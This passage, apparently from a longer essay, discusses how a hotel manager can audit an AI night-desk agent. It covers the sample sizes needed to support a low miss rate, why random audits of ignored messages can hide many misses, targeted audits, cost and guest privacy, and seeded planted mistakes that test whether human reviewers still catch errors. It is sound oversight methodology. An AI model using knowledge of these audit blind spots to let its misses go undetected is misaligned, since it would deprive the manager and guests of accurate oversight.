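The hotel would need fifteen months without a miss to support "under 1%". One miss in 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and she would need about 475 cases with only that miss to bring it back under 1%. At three sick guests a year, 300 cases would take a century, so evidence about them has to come mainly from matched pairs or from many hotels that use the same agent, though neither fully represents this desk.

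The calculation also assumes that somebody would have found any misses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no events" to ask how thoroughly people looked. The manager can audit a random sample of the messages the agent left alone, but the agent can pass even if it missed many that needed action. Say the agent leaves alone 8,700 of the 9,100 messages, and the manager checks 300 of those at random and finds that none needed action. Then probably fewer than 1% of the 8,700 needed action. But 1% of 8,700 is 87, and only 300 of the 9,100 messages needed action, so the agent could have missed 29% of them and still passed the audit.

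A better audit starts with the cases the agent is most likely to have missed. In shadow mode, these are the messages that the human clerk acted on and the agent did not. After shadow mode, the manager can check messages that the agent rated as almost worth a call, and the cases of guests who complained or left early. The agent therefore has to record what it saw and chose not to act on. The manager should still check some of these records at random, to catch problems that everyone overlooked.

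### Cost, privacy and careless checking

For a ninety-room hotel, the full procedure may cost more than a bad night would. Collecting judgements need not be expensive, though. PITCH's designers paid participants $35 for a 90-minute session, or about $3 for each of the 1,091 judgements, not counting the researchers' own time. Overlooking context can also cost money. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* cites a study of 400 visits in which doctors who missed clues about patients' circumstances tended to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 a visit. A hotel's mistakes may be cheaper. A small hotel could do the interviews, write ten matched pairs and replay one evening. A company that sells the same night agent to a thousand hotels can afford the full procedure and should pay for most of it.

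Privacy is a harder problem, because the most useful nights involve the illnesses and quarrels of guests who never agreed to become test material. PITCH's participants consented to the release of their conversations, could withdraw afterwards, and had their names removed. Real work has also been recorded in medicine. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* describes a programme at American veterans' hospitals that used recordings of real appointments. The programme tracked how often doctors asked about a sign that the patient's circumstances mattered, and how often they then adapted the treatment. Colleagues discussed the cases without names.

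But removing details from a record can also remove the cue. If the hotel deletes everything about the husband in 308, the test is useless. The staff would do better to write fictional nights that keep the structure of the real ones but change the couple, the illness and the reason for the message. The clerks have an interest in this too, because a recording made to test an agent could end up as evidence against one of them. Weber and Taneja say that an organisation must settle the legal basis for observation and the rights of the people observed before the agent starts watching.

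The last objection is that a record with few corrections may only mean that the manager has stopped checking. Weber and Taneja accept this and recommend seeded checks, in which somebody plants known mistakes among the agent's drafts to see whether the reviewer catches them. The result can also be used to adjust the count:

estimated mistakes = corrections made ÷ share of planted mistakes caught

If the manager catches four of ten planted mistakes and corrected two real ones last month, the agent probably made about five real mistakes that month. The estimate is rough with a sample of only ten, and it will be too low if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones. The planted mistakes should include some failures to reply, such as a text about a pharmacy that the agent appears to have left unanswered.
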